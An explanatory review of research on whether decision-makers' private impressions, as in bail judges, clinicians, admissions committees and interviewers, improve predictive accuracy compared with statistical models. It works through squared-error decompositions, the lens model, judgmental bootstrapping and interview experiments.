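# Private impressions in judgments about people, and how to test whether they improve accuracy

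## What the record shows and what only the decision-maker sees

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In the United States, this short hearing usually takes place within a day or two of the arrest. The judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judge has the current charge, the criminal record and, in some places, notes from an interview about the defendant's job and housing. The judge also sees the defendant, usually in the clothes they wore at arrest, and hears how they answer questions.

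A statistical model can make the same prediction from the charge and the record, but it can't use the defendant's manner, because nobody enters that in a database. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, trace the comparison between models and people back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 and conclude that, across a range of tasks, statistical models on average predict more accurately than people do. This is puzzling because the judge has information the model lacks, which we might expect to make the judge more accurate. The same puzzle comes up for interviewers who meet applicants and for doctors who talk to patients.

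People often confuse whether a judge's impression contains any information about what the defendant will do with whether using it makes that judge's predictions more accurate. Simple arithmetic shows that an impression can contain such information without improving the judge's predictions.

### Observable and private information

In this literature, "observable" means available to the model. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) write x for the observable information about a defendant, which both the model and the judge use to make predictions, and z for the additional information that only the judge has and uses. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) make the same division in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and call the information the model lacks "private information".

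Private information can be openly known and even written down. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges received a report on each defendant with a risk score and the facts behind it. The report also listed the defendant's race, gender and address, which count as private because the score did not use them. If someone rebuilt the score to include the address, the address would count as observable instead. The New York City data that Kleinberg and colleagues used had detailed information on only the most serious charge, so the details of any lesser charges were private too.

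An impression is private information that comes from seeing or hearing the person, such as a shaking voice. An out-of-state address missing from the model is also private information, but it is not an impression.

Judges' decisions also vary with things unrelated to the defendant. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding by Eren and Mocan that Louisiana judges give sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team loses a game it was expected to win. They cite another, by Heyes and Saberian, that immigration judges are 7 percent less likely to rule for an applicant when the temperature outside is 10 degrees higher. A bad mood and an informative impression both make a judge treat two people with the same record differently, and the data include neither, so an outside observer can't tell which one caused the difference.

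It is safer to call variation in a judgment "signal" if it tracks the outcome and "noise" if it doesn't, and to use data to find out which kind a given cue produces. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, instead sorts the cues in advance. It counts expressions of remorse and gang tattoos among the things a judge knows and an algorithm doesn't, and classifies demeanour, like fatigue, as noise. But nervous defendants may flee more often, in which case variation due to demeanour could be signal.

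### A reasoner who weighs everything correctly

If a judge knew what share of defendants with each combination of record and manner go on to miss court or get arrested again, and used that share as her prediction, seeing the defendant couldn't make her predictions worse on average. Her prediction would change only if nervous and calm defendants with the same record missed court or were rearrested at different rates, and it would then move to the actual rate for defendants like the one she sees.

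The mathematics is short. Let y be 1 if the defendant commits misconduct and 0 if not, and measure error by the squared difference between prediction and outcome, averaged over many defendants. Write E[y|x] for the true share of misconduct among people with record x, and E[y|x,z] for the true share among people with that record and that manner. Then:

error using x alone = error using x and z + average of (E[y|x,z] − E[y|x])²

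The last term is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and the error with both kinds of information is never the larger of the two.

Seeing the defendant helps an ideal judge on average, but not in every case. A calm defendant sometimes flees, and then a judge who lowered the estimated risk because of the calm has done worse than the record alone. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models a decision-maker who knows the true probabilities but sees only the facts that an algorithm selects. In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, showing up to ten facts selected for each home led to smaller errors than showing all 43 facts other than the price. The algorithm had access to the whole case, so it could withhold true facts that would have misled the decision-maker about that particular home, which nobody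 at a bail hearing can do for the judge.

The ideal judge's knowledge is also a lot to ask for. She has to know how bad a sign nervousness is for a person with this record, rather than just sense that it is a bad sign.

### When an informative impression makes predictions worse

Now take a real judge and collect everyone who appears before her with the same record x. Average her predictions for these people and call the average g(x). Her prediction for any one of them is then

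h = g(x) + e

where e, the residual, is the part of her judgment that the record doesn't account for. It holds her reaction to the defendant's manner, and her mood, and whatever else was going on that morning. The average g(x) need not be accurate. It is only what she usually says about people with this record. (Kleinberg and colleagues approximate it with a "predicted judge", a model trained on judges' past decisions instead of defendants' behaviour.)

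Would she have predicted better by sticking to g(x) every time? Expand the squared error:

(y − h)² = (y − g(x))² − 2e(y − g(x)) + e²

Then average over defendants. Because e averages zero within every record, the average of e² is the variance of e, the average of e times g(x) is zero, and the average of e times y is the covariance of y and e. What remains is

change in mean squared error from using e = Var(e) − 2Cov(y, e)

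Every departure from her own average, good or bad, adds to her error through the variance, and the covariance reduces that error when the departures line up with what defendants later do. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of y on e, which is how many points the true risk rises for each point the judge adds. The change is then Var(e) × (1 − 2 × slope), so the residual lowers her error only if the slope is greater than one half.

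The one half comes from squared error treating overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike. Suppose a defendant's manner justifies 5 extra points of risk. A judge who adds nothing is 5 points too low, and a judge who adds 10 is 5 points too high, so their squared errors are equal. A judge can therefore overreact by up to a factor of two and still be more accurate than if she had used only the file, but a larger overreaction makes her less accurate.

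Here is a case past that point. Every defendant in a group has a record that implies a 20% risk. Half seem nervous and half seem calm. The judge estimates 40% for the nervous ones and 0% for the calm ones, but the true risks are 25% and 15%. Her residual is plus or minus 0.20, so its variance is 0.04. Its covariance with the outcome is 0.01, and the slope is 0.25. Using the impression raises her mean squared error by 0.04 − 2(0.01) = 0.02. If she had moved her estimates by 5 points instead of 20, the variance and the covariance would both have been 0.0025, and using the impression would have lowered her error by 0.0025.

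| Judge's reaction to manner | Says for nervous | Says for calm | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 0.1600 |
| 5 points | 25% | 15% | 0.1575 |
| 10 points | 30% | 10% | 0.1600 |
| 20 points | 40% | 0% | 0.1800 |

The judge who moves by 20 points is right that nervous defendants are riskier. She could point to real cases, and a study that only checked whether nervousness predicts misconduct would support her. Her predictions are still worse than those based on the file alone. In this example, perfect use of the impression would reduce her error by 0.0025, while her actual use increases it by eight times that amount. Weak cues are dangerous because they can improve predictions only slightly, but there is no limit on how strongly a person may feel about them.

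Three results need separate names. If nervous and calm defendants had both turned out to have a 20% risk, the impression would have held no information, the slope would be zero, and any reaction at all would be a loss. In the worked example the impression holds information and the judge gives it too much weight, which shows up as a slope between zero and one half. With a slope above one half she uses it well enough to gain, though only a slope of exactly 1 means that the size of her reaction is right. (A slope above 1 means that she reacts too timidly, and a negative slope means that she reads the cue backwards.)

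Different causes can produce the same low slope, however. A second judge might add exactly the right 5 points for nervousness but make predictions that also drift up and down with her mood, typically by 8 or 9 points. Her slope would be about 0.25 too. In general, if the residual consists of a correctly sized signal plus unrelated noise, the change in error is the variance of the noise minus the variance of the signal, so the residual as a whole increases error whenever the noise has the larger variance. The first judge should react less to what she sees, whereas the second already adjusts by the right amount and would gain most from keeping her mood out of her predictions.

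Overweighting impressions also leads to wrong decisions, even when an official never states a percentage. Suppose the judge jails anyone whose risk she puts above 30%. She will jail every nervous defendant in the example, though none has a true risk that high. Or suppose she has room to jail only one of two people. One is calm, with a record that implies 35%, and the other is nervous, with a record that implies 20%. If manner is worth 5 points either way, the true risks are 30% and 25%. She estimates 15% and 40%, so she jails the nervous person, when the record alone would have led her to correctly choose the calm one.

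The comparison so far has been between a judge and her own average. Comparing a judge with the best available model is a different test, and *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly it can mislead. In the paper's example, the outcome is the sum of an observable factor, a private factor and some chance. The model estimates the observable factor precisely. The expert knows both factors but registers only whether each is above or below average, and does so somewhat inconsistently. For many ordinary distributions of the two factors, the expert loses to the model, sometimes even after a statistician rescales the expert's answers. Yet those answers contain information about the private factor that no model of the observable data could supply. An expert who ignored the private factor might lose by a similar margin, so you can't distinguish the two experts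 by their scores. Alur and colleagues test for the private information directly by checking whether the expert's judgments still track outcomes among people with nearly identical records.

Ludwig and Mullainathan describe two extremes for a judge who can override a model's recommendation and has information the model lacks. At one extreme, the judge is right whenever the two disagree, and the model would have made the same recommendation as the judge if it had been given the extra information. At the other, the judge has drawn the wrong conclusion from the extra information, which would not have changed the model's recommendation.

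### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Applying the one-half condition to real judges requires y for every defendant, and y is missing for a large share of them. A person in jail can't skip a court date, so no one learns whether they would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that American judges often set a sum of money, and whether the defendant gets out then depends on whether they can pay it. The problem also arises outside the courts, since firms see job performance only for the people they hired, and universities see grades only for the students they admitted.

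If judges went by the record alone, one could estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. Some researchers do this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of a Virginia sentencing tool in which Stevenson and Doleac gave each detained person the reoffending rate of released people with the same risk score. But the assumption fails when judges also use information missing from the record. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos, which judges might see but the data don't record. If judges never release young defendants with these tattoos, all the young people with known outcomes are people without them. Anyone who assumes that the rest would behave as well will badly underestimate the misconduct that would follow if a model released all young defendants.

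In the nervous-defendant example, the judge who jails everyone above 30% releases only calm defendants, so only their outcomes are known. Nobody can compute her slope from her own cases. She never sees a nervous defendant come back to court, so she can't learn from experience that 40% was too high.

Angelova and colleagues tested how much the missing outcomes matter by filling them in the two most extreme ways, once as if every jailed defendant would have behaved perfectly and once as if every one would have committed misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the risk score ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on how the outcomes were filled in.

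Researchers can sometimes work out how risky the jailed defendants were, usually by using the court's rota. Which judge hears a case often depends on who is on duty that day. If so, the judges at one courthouse get caseloads that are alike on average, in both recorded and unrecorded respects. Researchers call this assignment quasi-random because nobody drew lots. Suppose a second judge in the same courthouse releases everybody, and 20% of her defendants commit misconduct. The first judge releases only the calm half of an equivalent caseload, and 15% of those commit misconduct. If the two caseloads are alike, the half that the first judge jailed must have had a risk of 25%, because 15% and 25% average to 20%. The researcher can calculate this without knowing that those defendants were jailed because they were nervous.

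No real judge releases everyone, so Angelova and colleagues compare many judges of differing leniency. They measure how misconduct among those released changes as judges release more people, then extrapolate to the point where everyone is released. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of that extrapolation.

Another method avoids the missing outcomes by only ever jailing more people. Suppose that one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and hypothetically jails the ten with the highest risk scores. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, so the researcher can compare their misconduct with that of the strict judge's 80. Jailing someone whom a judge released requires no guess about the outcome, since a person in jail commits no misconduct of either kind, whereas releasing someone whom a judge jailed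 would require one. Kleinberg and colleagues rely on this asymmetry. They also point out that the lenient judge may have been unusually good at picking the ten people she jailed herself, in which case the score would get credit for her judgment, and they test for that separately.

Statisticians are still working on the general problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method of jailing additional people a heuristic and replaces it with a formal theory. The theory uses the assignment of judges to cases as an "instrument", meaning something that changes whether a person goes free without otherwise changing what they would do. Bail fits that condition imperfectly, because two judges may both release a defendant but set different sums, and a person with more money at stake has more reason to turn up. When the judge may see more than the record,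 *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of scoring errors. Its single-figure estimates assume that, among people with the same record, release is unrelated to how they would have behaved. That assumption rules out private impressions that both influence the judge's decision and predict behavior.

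### When a judge's other aims look like error

The formula also uses h, the judge's prediction, but judges seldom state one. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention an exception. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down their expectations for 960 defendants, and the correlation between these and reoffending over the next twenty years was only about 0.2. Normally researchers have only the decision, so they infer from a release that the judge thought the risk was low.

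That inference fails if the judge wants something besides low risk. Suppose a judge predicts risk perfectly and releases anyone below 30%, but raises the limit to 45% for a parent who is raising small children alone. She knows these parents are riskier and accepts the risk for the sake of the children, but a researcher who reads every release as a forecast of low risk would conclude that she underestimates it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias, because the analysis leaves out part of what the decision-maker gets, or hopes to get, from the decision.

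The size of the problem depends on the kind of decision. A judge passing sentence may consider deterrence, remorse and what the offender deserves, so even if a model predicts reoffending better than the judge, that is very little evidence about whether the sentences were wrong. Angelova and colleagues place college admissions in the same category. Researchers study bail largely because the law narrows the judge's aim to a prediction. In New York, judges at the time were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, while judges in most other places also considered the risk of a new crime.

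Judges may not keep to the law. They might worry about violence far more than about missed court dates, or go easier on some groups of people. Researchers can repeat the analysis with several kinds of misconduct and for separate groups of defendants. If the apparent errors remain, a hidden aim is less likely, but these checks cannot detect aims that nobody measured, and the New York data recorded neither employment nor family circumstances. Angelova and colleagues note that a judge who does worse than the risk score because of some extra-legal aim has still fallen short of the legal task, but has not necessarily mispredicted anyone's behavior.

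A judge's strictness can also look like error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe strictness as a preference between two mistakes, jailing people who would have done no harm and releasing people who will do some. A judge with a high release rate (the share of defendants she releases before trial) will tend to have a higher misconduct rate (the share of those released who miss court or are arrested again before the case ends), even if she ranks defendants flawlessly, because releasing more people means releasing riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore hold the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, they compare her misconduct rate with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This separates her choice of whom to release from her leniency.

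## Clinicians and admissions committees compared with statistical copies of themselves

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone looks over the information and forms a judgment, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines the information using fixed weights. A professor who reads an application and forms a view of the applicant is also predicting clinically, because the term isn't limited to medicine. Meehl reviewed 20 studies and concluded that the formulas led to better decisions, according to Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016).

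Meehl's distinction concerns who combines the information, so a person may still collect it. A clinician can rate how hostile a patient seems from 1 to 5 and enter that rating in the formula, which makes the impression observable in the sense used above. In one early study of patients after shock therapy, a formula predicted much better than psychiatric staff, even though its inputs were vague impressions of the kind the staff formed every day. An impression can therefore be worth recording even if the person who formed it is bad at deciding how much it should count.

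### The broken leg

Meehl also made the best argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the clinician should overrule the formula and predict that he will stay home. No formula could include every such fact, because each is too rare for anyone to estimate its weight from past cases.

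The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* notes that people can identify a broken leg with high accuracy and that it is closely tied to staying home. Impressions usually have neither feature. A clinician can be wrong about whether a patient is hostile, and hostility may change the odds of the outcome only a little. It is also easy to overreact to a hostile manner, but hard to overreact to a broken leg, because the leg reduces the chance of a trip to the movies to almost nothing.

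When a person overrides a formula's yes-or-no prediction, a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the formula is normally right 90% of the time, a new fact has to raise its chance of error from 10% to above 50% to justify an override. Few impressions could raise it that much, though a broken leg easily does.

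Mistaken exceptions to a formula can quickly cancel out the benefit of real ones. In one example, a formula predicts that 100 people will go to the movies, and 90 do. One of the ten who stay home has a broken leg. A clinician spots him, but also treats nine others as exceptions, though they are no more likely than anyone else to stay home. About eight of those nine go to the movies and one stays home. The clinician has corrected two errors and introduced eight, so the number of correct predictions falls from 90 to 84.

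Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have a fact as clear as a broken leg. The evidence on how often they think they have one is mostly indirect. If clinicians often found real exceptions and seldom imagined them, they should beat formulas in a good share of studies. Meehl wrote in his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5 percent of 136 studies favored the clinician. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the formula was typically at least as accurate as the person in those studies, but caution that the studies concerned medical and psychological decisions. Where the two tied, clinicians may have spotted some real exceptions and imagined about as many. Counting the imagined ones directly requires a record of each override and what happened afterwards. Studies of bail judges with risk scores come closer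 to providing that.

### Copying the judge

The formulas in these studies usually get their weights from past outcomes, which aren't always available. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who estimates from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide, and who only occasionally learns what happened to the caller. Goldberg proposed building a model of the psychologist to improve such predictions without collecting outcomes.

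To build a statistical copy of the psychologist, a researcher first records the same facts about every caller, such as sex, the number of past attempts and whether a weapon is available. The psychologist then rates each caller's risk. Next, the researcher runs a linear regression to predict the ratings from the facts, which finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings. For each new caller, the researcher multiplies the facts by these weights and uses the total in place of the psychologist's rating. No step uses data on what later happened to the callers. Researchers call this method judgmental bootstrapping, and it is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also known as bootstrapping.

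Goldberg explains that a copy with no new information can predict better than the original because people get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they don't always give the same rating to the same facts. These fluctuations can only reduce accuracy, and the regression averages them out. In the notation used earlier, the judge's prediction is g(x) + e, and the copy is a straight-line approximation of g(x) with e removed. (The "predicted judge" of the bail studies is a later, more flexible version of the same idea.) The copy also loses anything valid in e, along with any part of g(x) that a weighted sum can't express, such as a rule that one symptom matters only when another is present.

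Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a statistical copy of them will also give that information the wrong weight.

An experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, shows how much consistency can improve accuracy. They taught people to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and color according to a rule. After long practice with feedback, one participant's judgments correlated 0.84 with the right answers. A linear model of those judgments correlated 0.89 with them, even though a weighted sum could not fully express the rule.

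### Twenty-nine clinicians and one admissions committee

Goldberg tested the method on data that Meehl had collected from real patients. The data included 861 profiles from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that yields a profile of scores on different scales. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, in roughly equal numbers. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings, using 11 MMPI scores as predictors, and compared the ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses.

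Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed the pattern across the scales mattered more than any single score, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

| Predictor | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Copy of typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate copy | 0.43 |
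| Regression fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The copies beat 86% of the clinicians they were based on. The advantage was small, but it wasn't limited to the profiles used to build the copies. When Goldberg built each copy from a seventh of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the copy still beat its clinician 79% of the time.

The results varied between hospitals. Goldberg marks three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, which presumably means that staff there made the diagnosis without consulting the test. In the two smaller ones, with 77 and 42 patients, the copies did better by 0.02 and 0.10. In the largest, with 181 patients, the typical clinician did better by 0.07. The overall result is good evidence that copying can help, but weaker evidence that it helps everywhere.

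*A case study of graduate admissions* (Dawes, 1971) examined real decisions by an admissions committee. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, the study covered one committee's judgments of 111 cases, with four cues from paper files and later faculty ratings of the students as the outcome. The predictions of a statistical copy of the committee had a correlation with the faculty ratings 0.06 higher than the committee's own judgments did. According to the study's abstract, reprinted on the site *Model vs Expert*, a linear combination of the variables the committee considered also predicted graduate success better than the committee did.

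Two of the conventional variables each predicted better alone than the committee did with all its information. Dawes accepted that other qualities might matter, but thought the committee could name them only vaguely and had no way to assess them. He concluded that trying to assess them had made its judgments less accurate. The comparison with single variables doesn't quite establish this, because the committee could also have predicted worse because it weighted the recorded information poorly. The committee's statistical copy provides a better test, since it keeps roughly the same weights and drops everything else, and it still predicted better than the committee.

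The selective labels problem complicates this comparison because professors rated only students whom the committee had admitted. Selection narrows the range of the committee's ratings more than the range of any single test score or grade, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. Some of the committee's apparent disadvantage could therefore come from having already rejected the applicants it rated worst.

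### Splitting a judge's accuracy into parts

The lens model shows when a judge should beat the copy. It goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who thought of people as judging something they can't observe directly by looking at cues related to it. In an example from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013), pathologists judge the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and researchers compare their judgments with how many months the patients survived.

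The researcher fits two linear models to the same recorded features of the slides, one to predict survival and one to predict the pathologist's judgments. The lens model equation then splits the pathologist's accuracy, r, as follows:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the pathologist's judgments and survival.
- Re is the correlation between survival and the best linear prediction of it, so it measures how predictable survival is from the recorded features.
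- Rs is the same thing for the pathologist's judgments, and measures how closely they follow a fixed weighted sum.
- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high if the pathologist weights the features much as the survival data would.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the part of survival and the part of the judgments that the linear models miss.

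The equation follows from splitting both survival and judgment into a predicted part and a leftover part. Regression leftovers are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, so the cross terms are zero. The remaining terms reflect the correlation between the two predicted parts and the correlation between the two leftovers.

A copy follows its weighted sum perfectly, so its Rs is 1. The second term is then zero, which leaves G·Re as the copy's accuracy. The copy gains accuracy from its consistency but loses whatever C contributed to the judge's accuracy.

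C measures valid knowledge that the linear model misses. Suppose a pathologist notices something on the slides that nobody recorded, and patients with that feature die sooner than the recorded features would suggest. The errors in the linear model of her judgments will then correlate with the errors in the linear model of survival, so C won't be zero. The same can happen if she uses recorded features in a valid way that a weighted sum can't capture.

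A judge with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.8 weights the cues well and follows her own weights fairly closely. If C is 0, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43, while her copy's is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. To match her copy, she needs another 0.108 from the second term. The two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so each 0.1 of C adds 0.048, and she matches her copy when C is about 0.23.

For any C between 0 and 0.23, this judge has valid information that the copy lacks, but still predicts worse than the copy. The break-even point differs slightly from the earlier one-half rule because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of predictions. If a judge's estimates were all twice as far from the average as they should be, her squared error would be larger, but her correlation would be unchanged.

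Goldberg's clinicians had valid knowledge that their statistical copies lacked, but too little to make up for their inconsistency. On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. With those values, the leftover part of the ratings raised the typical clinician's correlation by about 0.045, but inconsistency lowered it by about 0.07. The typical clinician would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match the copy.

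When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, Rs rose to 0.89 and C rose to 0.13. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a copy of them. Each clinician's leftovers had apparently contained some useful knowledge mixed with a lot of noise, and averaging removed much of the noise. So a judge with a low C may still have noticed something useful. Averaging takes a lot of work, though, because every clinician has to rate every case.

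### What the reviews find

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks. People's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, against 0.64 for their copies. The average C was 0.05 and the median was 0. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.)

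The average is low partly because of the tasks researchers chose. Most were laboratory experiments, often with two or three cues and an outcome that the experimenter had generated from them. In such a task, there may be nothing useful to know beyond the cues. Many experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was 0. That assumption is reasonable for artificial tasks but provides little evidence about judges who meet people.

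| Type of task or judge | Average C | Copy's average lead over the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers gave the judges the cue values | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Judges had to work out the cue values | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Novices | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.01 |

C was higher when judges had to work out the cues for themselves, which Karelaia and Hogarth take as a sign that the judges were using information missing from the researchers' models. Experts had the highest C, and their statistical copies were barely more accurate than they were. This is the review's best evidence that unmodelled knowledge can be worth keeping. But it comes from only 27 tasks with experts, and even there the accuracy gained from that knowledge only roughly offset the accuracy lost to inconsistency.

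Kaufmann and Wittmann studied 35 papers, leaving out tasks in which judges received feedback because people seldom get it in real life. They found no clear evidence that the judge's expertise made a difference, but they also found that copies did better than people overall. One of the exceptions in their data is a study by Grebstein, in which ten clinicians estimated IQ from summaries of the Rorschach inkblot test and beat their copies by 0.14 and 0.17 in two comparisons. Five students did the same task and beat theirs by 0.19, so clinical experience is unlikely to explain the result.

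The earlier review by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann covered 31 studies and left out C because past work had put its average at only 0.08. That makes sense for estimating how accurate the copies are, which doesn't depend on C. But C is the most relevant number for the question of private information. In the worked example above, a C of 0.08 would have closed more than a third of the gap between judge and copy.

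*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concludes that copying improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) recommends copying when data on outcomes are missing or poor, and otherwise recommends a model fitted to the outcomes. In Goldberg's data, copying raised the typical clinician's correlation from 0.28 to 0.31, while the regression fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46. Most of the shortfall arose because clinicians weighted the scales poorly, which copying can't fix.

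Bishop and Trout draw a much stronger conclusion from research on formulas and experts. They argue that experts making high-stakes judgments would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a simple formula. This is sound advice for someone whose departures from the formula resemble those of Goldberg's typical clinician, but it would be bad advice for someone who has just seen something relevant that the formula leaves out, such as a man's leg in a cast.

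### Judges who saw only the file

Goldberg's clinicians rated patients they had never met, using the same profiles of test scores that were entered into the model. Any part of their ratings that the model failed to reproduce therefore came from inconsistency or from a use of the profile that a weighted sum couldn't express. It couldn't have come from a reaction to a patient's manner. The same is true of the many other lens model studies that used paper profiles.

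Rs measures only how well a weighted sum fits the judgments, so even "consistency" is a slightly misleading name for it. A clinician who always applied the same complicated rule would have an Rs below 1 despite being perfectly consistent. Researchers can show a judge the same profile twice to test whether an Rs below 1 reflects a complicated rule, which would give the same answer both times, or a passing mood, which probably wouldn't. Levi's study of nine nuclear medicine physicians, which both Kaufmann reviews include, had 60 such repeats alongside its 280 patient profiles.

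This check is much harder when the judge meets the person. An interviewer can't meet the same applicant for the first time twice, and the applicant won't behave identically at a second meeting. A statistical copy of the interviewer based on the applicant's file would leave out the interviewer's passing moods and any reaction to the applicant's manner. We can't tell from studies of judgments based on written files how much accuracy would be lost as a result.

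## Interviewers who predict grades and job performance

An interview gives a decision-maker private information, and a researcher can test whether it improves accuracy by withholding it in some cases. The same person can predict how some applicants will do after interviewing them and how others will do from their files alone, and the researcher can compare the accuracy of the two sets of predictions. Most of the criticism concerns unstructured interviews, in which interviewers choose their own questions and may ask each applicant different ones.

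In 1979, a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. As Dana, Dawes and Peterson recount in *Belief in the unstructured interview* (2013), DeVaul and colleagues (1987) compared them with the students the school had initially accepted. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, the two groups did not differ meaningfully in dropout, academic performance, clinical performance or honors.

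Because of the law, the school could see how people it had rejected performed, which avoided the selective labels problem. If the interviewers' impressions predicted success, the students they had preferred should have done better, provided that both groups had similar records. If the school had overlooked weak grades in applicants who interviewed well, the groups could have performed equally even though the interviews helped predict performance. With a group of only 50, the comparison could also have missed a modest difference. Still, Milstein and colleagues (1981) found a similar result at Yale's medical school. They followed 24 applicants whom Yale had accepted but who went elsewhere, and 27 whom Yale had rejected after an interview and who attended the same schools. Yale's decisions were unrelated to the students' performance.

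If interviews neither improve nor reduce accuracy, a school loses little by holding them, and they may make applicants more likely to accept an offer. To find out whether interviews reduce accuracy, researchers need the same people to make predictions with and without an interview. Dana and colleagues knew of little earlier evidence of this kind, and none showing that unstructured interviews make predictions less accurate.

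### Predicting a student's grades

Dana and colleagues paid 76 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University to predict another student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. Each participant learned the other student's age, major, year and course schedule, and then interviewed them for 20 minutes. After the interview and before the prediction, the experimenters told the participant the student's GPA from earlier semesters and explained that this prior GPA was, by itself, the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Then 68 of the participants predicted the GPA of a second student, whom they hadn't interviewed, from background information and prior GPA.

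In a second experiment, 64 other students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual GPA, participants conducted the interview | Correlation with actual GPA, participants watched a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Prior GPA alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Participants without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Participants with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

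In the first experiment, participants predicted much less accurately for the student they had interviewed than for the one they hadn't. Repeating the prior GPA they had been given would have been more accurate than either set of predictions.

In the second experiment, the interview made almost no difference to accuracy. Prior GPA predicted the new interviewees' grades less well. One interviewee's GPA fell from 3.23 to 2.65, and another's rose from 2.65 to 3.31. Accuracy without an interview was 0.26, compared with 0.61 in the first experiment. Participants made those predictions in the same way in both experiments, so the new interviewees' grades were probably harder to predict. An interview can distract people from a good cue, but here the cue was weaker, so there was less accuracy to lose.

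Both results depend on very few interviewees. The first experiment had only seven GPAs to predict, from five students, and the second had eight. When Dana and colleagues pooled the experiments, access to an interview was still associated with significantly lower accuracy, but most of the evidence for harm comes from the first experiment. The results are good evidence that an interview can reduce accuracy, but they don't show how often this happens, particularly with professional interviewers, because the participants were undergraduates guessing grades.

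The lens model equation gives a rough estimate of what participants gained by departing from prior GPA. Across the interview types in the first experiment, their predictions correlated about 0.58 on average with prior GPA, which itself correlated 0.65 with the actual grades. If the departures had been pure noise, the predictions would have correlated about 0.58 × 0.65, or 0.38, with the actual grades. The observed correlation was slightly lower, at 0.31. With only seven grades, this can't rule out a little useful information in the departures, but it shows no sign of any.

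### Answers chosen by a rule

Some of the interviewees in the first experiment secretly gave meaningless answers. Dana and colleagues randomly divided the interviewers into three groups. In the natural group, interviewers could ask anything. In the accurate group, they could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and the interviewee answered truthfully. The random group had the same restriction, but after a break halfway through, the interviewee chose each answer by looking at the first letters of the last two words in the question. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the interviewee answered yes or chose the first option. Otherwise, the interviewee answered no or chose the second.

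Under this rule, "Are you good at math?" gets a yes, because A and M are both in the first half of the alphabet. "Do you study late at night?" gets a no, because N is in the second half. The answers were unrelated to the student's real habits, and the rule produced roughly equal numbers of yeses and noes.
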